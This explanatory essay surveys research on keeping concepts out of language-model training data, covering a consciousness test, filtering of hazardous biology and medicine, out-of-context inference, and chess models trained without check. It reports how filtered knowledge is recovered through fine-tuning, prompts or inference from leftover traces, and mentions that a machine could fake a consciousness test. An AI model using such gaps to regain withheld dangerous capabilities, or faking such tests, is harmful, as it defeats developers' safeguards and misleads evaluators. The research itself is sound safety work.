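The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed withholding a concept for a different purpose, to test whether an AI is conscious. A chatbot that talks about its feelings may just be imitating people, since its training data are full of such talk. In their AI Consciousness Test, developers therefore "box in" a system by keeping it away from everything people have written about consciousness and the mind. They then ask it increasingly difficult questions. An easy one is whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts, while harder ones involve philosophical puzzles about consciousness. At the most demanding level, they check whether the system comes up with a concept of consciousness on its own and uses it.

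Schneider and Turner claim only that passing their test is sufficient for consciousness, so it is no objection that babies and most animals would fail. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021), the philosophers David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". It is meant to convince people who doubt that a talking machine is conscious because they think consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how it works inside. But the test relies only on what the machine says, so these people should doubt it for the same reason. People who are happy to judge by conversation need the test less. Udell and Schwitzgebel suspect that few researchers have the kind of doubt the test could settle, and they point out that a well-designed machine could always fake a pass.

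It is also hard to remove every trace of a concept from the training data. Deleting the word "consciousness" and all philosophy of mind would leave novels in which people dream, feel pain and wonder what others are thinking. A system that passed Schneider's test might have put the concept together from these traces. If the developers removed every such passage, they might not have enough text left to teach the system to hold a conversation. Schneider's test and STEM AI therefore both need a dataset that implies nothing about the missing concept, even though a system passes the test by rebuilding the concept and STEM AI is meant to prevent that.

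### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the researchers removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A weaker filter, used in the last stage of training, kept flagged documents that a small language model classified as harmless.

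Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent on the multiple-choice test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

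The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topic. The filtered models remained resistant to this training for all 10,000 steps, while methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression methods but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and were not just failing to show it.

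The result was different when the material was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the relevant summary. A filter therefore offers little protection if a model can search the web. The result is weaker evidence about concepts, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary.

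Much of the test covers particular findings that other documents would not imply. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness, which models can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, the concept of a person would be among the hardest to filter out.

### A model that has never studied medicine

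In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed the whole field of medicine from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, while trying to keep biology. One method deleted whole documents, and another deleted only the medical words and phrases within them. The second method worked better. With it, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were deleted, the fraction was about 1/30.

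The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. In response to a question about bone cysts, one described them as a type of bacteria. The models had not worked out medicine from biology, even though the two fields overlap. But they were small, and a person who had read only biology textbooks would also do badly on a medical exam.

Linear probes could still distinguish medical words from others almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the difference in accuracy shrank as the models grew. The probes did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which doesn't require a concept of medicine.

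A filter also has to catch nearly everything. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to withhold the Spanish. The benefit of filtering fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. They also report that a classifier for hazardous biology catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are irrelevant. It would still miss 20,000 out of a million relevant documents. The accidental leakage into vintage models shows how easily unwanted text gets through. Shilov and colleagues expect such mistakes to matter more as models learn more from each example.

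### An unnamed city

Even a perfect filter might leave enough clues for a model to work out what is missing. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving Paris a meaningless name, "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between this city and others, such as that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance places the city on a circle through France, West Africa and eastern Canada. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

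Each model was fine-tuned on roughly 25,000 statements about five such cities. Without writing out any reasoning, it could then answer questions about a city's country and its food, and when asked which city a code name stood for, it answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, the model essentially failed, so it must have worked out the answer during fine-tuning.

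In other tasks, the models had to infer how biased a coin was, or identify a function from its inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 could often write down simple functions such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. In the hardest version, the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, and the model identified the pair only slightly more often than chance. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues still thought it unlikely that the models of the time could piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because that would require much more complex inferences.

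GPT-3.5's training data already covered where Paris is and what people eat there, though, and only the link between the city and its code name was missing. Later results have the same limitation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it came from that century. The model generalized beyond the bird names, but its earlier training data had included a great deal about the nineteenth century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) looks for simple causes of such results inside the network. Fine-tuning may just push the model towards a concept it already has.

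Stronger models are better at finding hidden structure, at least when the clues are in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could work out how a set of items was arranged, for example in a line, and then use the arrangement. Many of the leading models it tested, a group that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did markedly better than open models, but none solved the task completely. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), models had to notice that a hidden context had changed which answers were right. Larger models noticed this more often than smaller ones, but language models as a group noticed it less often than people. The best models in that study included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so these results are already somewhat out of date.

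### Chess without check

The clearest test comes from chess. A king that is under attack is in check, and the player must respond immediately by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the attack. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on games in which nobody was ever in check. The games still contained traces of the concept, because players may never make a move that exposes their own king to attack. For example, a piece that shields the king from a rook never moves out of the rook's line.

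The researchers then showed the models positions in which the king was in check. When only legal replies were considered, the models' first choice matched the human player's move in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for normally trained models. This shows that the models could choose well among the legal replies, but not that they knew which replies were legal.

To address this, a second test used pairs of positions and two moves by the same piece. One move was legal only in the first position, and the other only in the second. Choosing at random would give the legal move in both positions for 25 per cent of pairs, and always choosing the same move would never do so. The smallest model succeeded in 65 per cent of pairs and the largest in 78 per cent, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for normally trained models.

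The models had therefore learned part of the concept. They could partly distinguish the moves that would leave the king under attack, but had not learned that a player must always answer a check. After a check by a knight, which cannot be blocked, the smallest model gave legal moves only 57 per cent of its probability. Training on about 3,000 replies to such checks raised this to 90 per cent, but in positions where the only legal reply was to block, the figure fell from 39 to 35 per cent. A person who understood why the king must escape a knight's check would also see why it must be shielded from a rook. The model seems to have learned separate responses to different kinds of check, much as the Othello network learned narrow rules.

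Check is also a definable concept (grade 3), because the pieces and their moves are enough to define it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model could rebuild a concept without such a definition.

### Why better models are both more and less ignorant

Marosi and Antal also varied how many examples a model could learn from. In most of these experiments, the positions with a check stayed in the text, but the model was not rewarded for predicting the replies. For each position, they compared the odds of a legal reply (the chance of a legal reply divided by the chance of an illegal one) with the odds for a normally trained model. The ratio was roughly

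(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here f is the share of examples that remain, and τ measures how much the model learns about the skill from the rest of the data, relative to the skill's own examples. Early in training, τ was about 0.15, so a model with no examples had about 13 per cent of the normal odds. Later τ fell to about 0.014, and the odds fell to 1.4 per cent of normal. The gap widened because the normal model was learning faster. If a filter had missed a tenth of the examples, the later figure would have been about 11 per cent, or eight times as high. The formula worked well for check and for the capitals of countries, but it needed further adjustment for other skills.

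The widening gap makes filtering look better as models improve, and Rathi and Radford found the same with medicine. But Marosi and Antal found that the better a model was at everything else, the less data it needed to acquire the missing skill. At the end of training, chess models needed less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model would, or 3 to 8 per cent counting a short warm-up. The reduction was much smaller for an arbitrary rule that swapped each correct reply for an unrelated move, so the models had not just become faster at learning anything. The filtered models still needed 5 to 20 times as much data as models that had learned the skill and then had it removed.

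Marosi and Antal also filtered out 97 per cent of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. The model later closed half of the gap with about 2 per cent of the training that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. They note that O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology with only 0.055 per cent as many tokens as the original training, while the Rust model's extra training went up to 13 per cent. But O'Brien and colleagues' tokens were all about the missing topic, whereas Rust makes up only about 0.2 per cent of ordinary training text. The extra text about Rust therefore came to roughly 0.03 per cent of the original total, which is less than the biology models received. A better explanation for the Rust model's recovery may be that Rust resembles other programming languages, so the model already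 had most of the concepts, while many facts about biology have to be learned one at a time.

### What a filter can and cannot withhold

Filtering works best on facts that the rest of the data doesn't imply, because even a more capable model cannot infer them from what remains. The model can still get such a fact from a prompt, a web search or an experiment, and it may need to see it only once.

Filtering out a concept is less reliable when traces of it remain in the data, because a more capable model can infer more from them. Developers can remove the traces too, but they soon lose useful material. Every legal move in chess respects the safety of the king, so a dataset with no trace of check would contain no real chess. For STEM AI, removing the traces of people would eliminate much of engineering and medicine. The experiments with medicine and chess suggest that models of up to 2 billion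 weights rebuild such concepts only in part. The models of 7 billion weights were trained on a few per cent of the Rust documents or could still read the withheld answers, so they don't show what a model of that size could do with traces alone. Nobody has published a similar test on a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which could also reason about the gaps for hours instead of answering at once.

If a concept left no traces in the training data, the model won't rebuild it as long as the data stay the same, but the data change once people use the system. For example, if STEM AI proposed a thousand bridges and its developers rejected the ugly ones, those rejections would be its first data about human taste.
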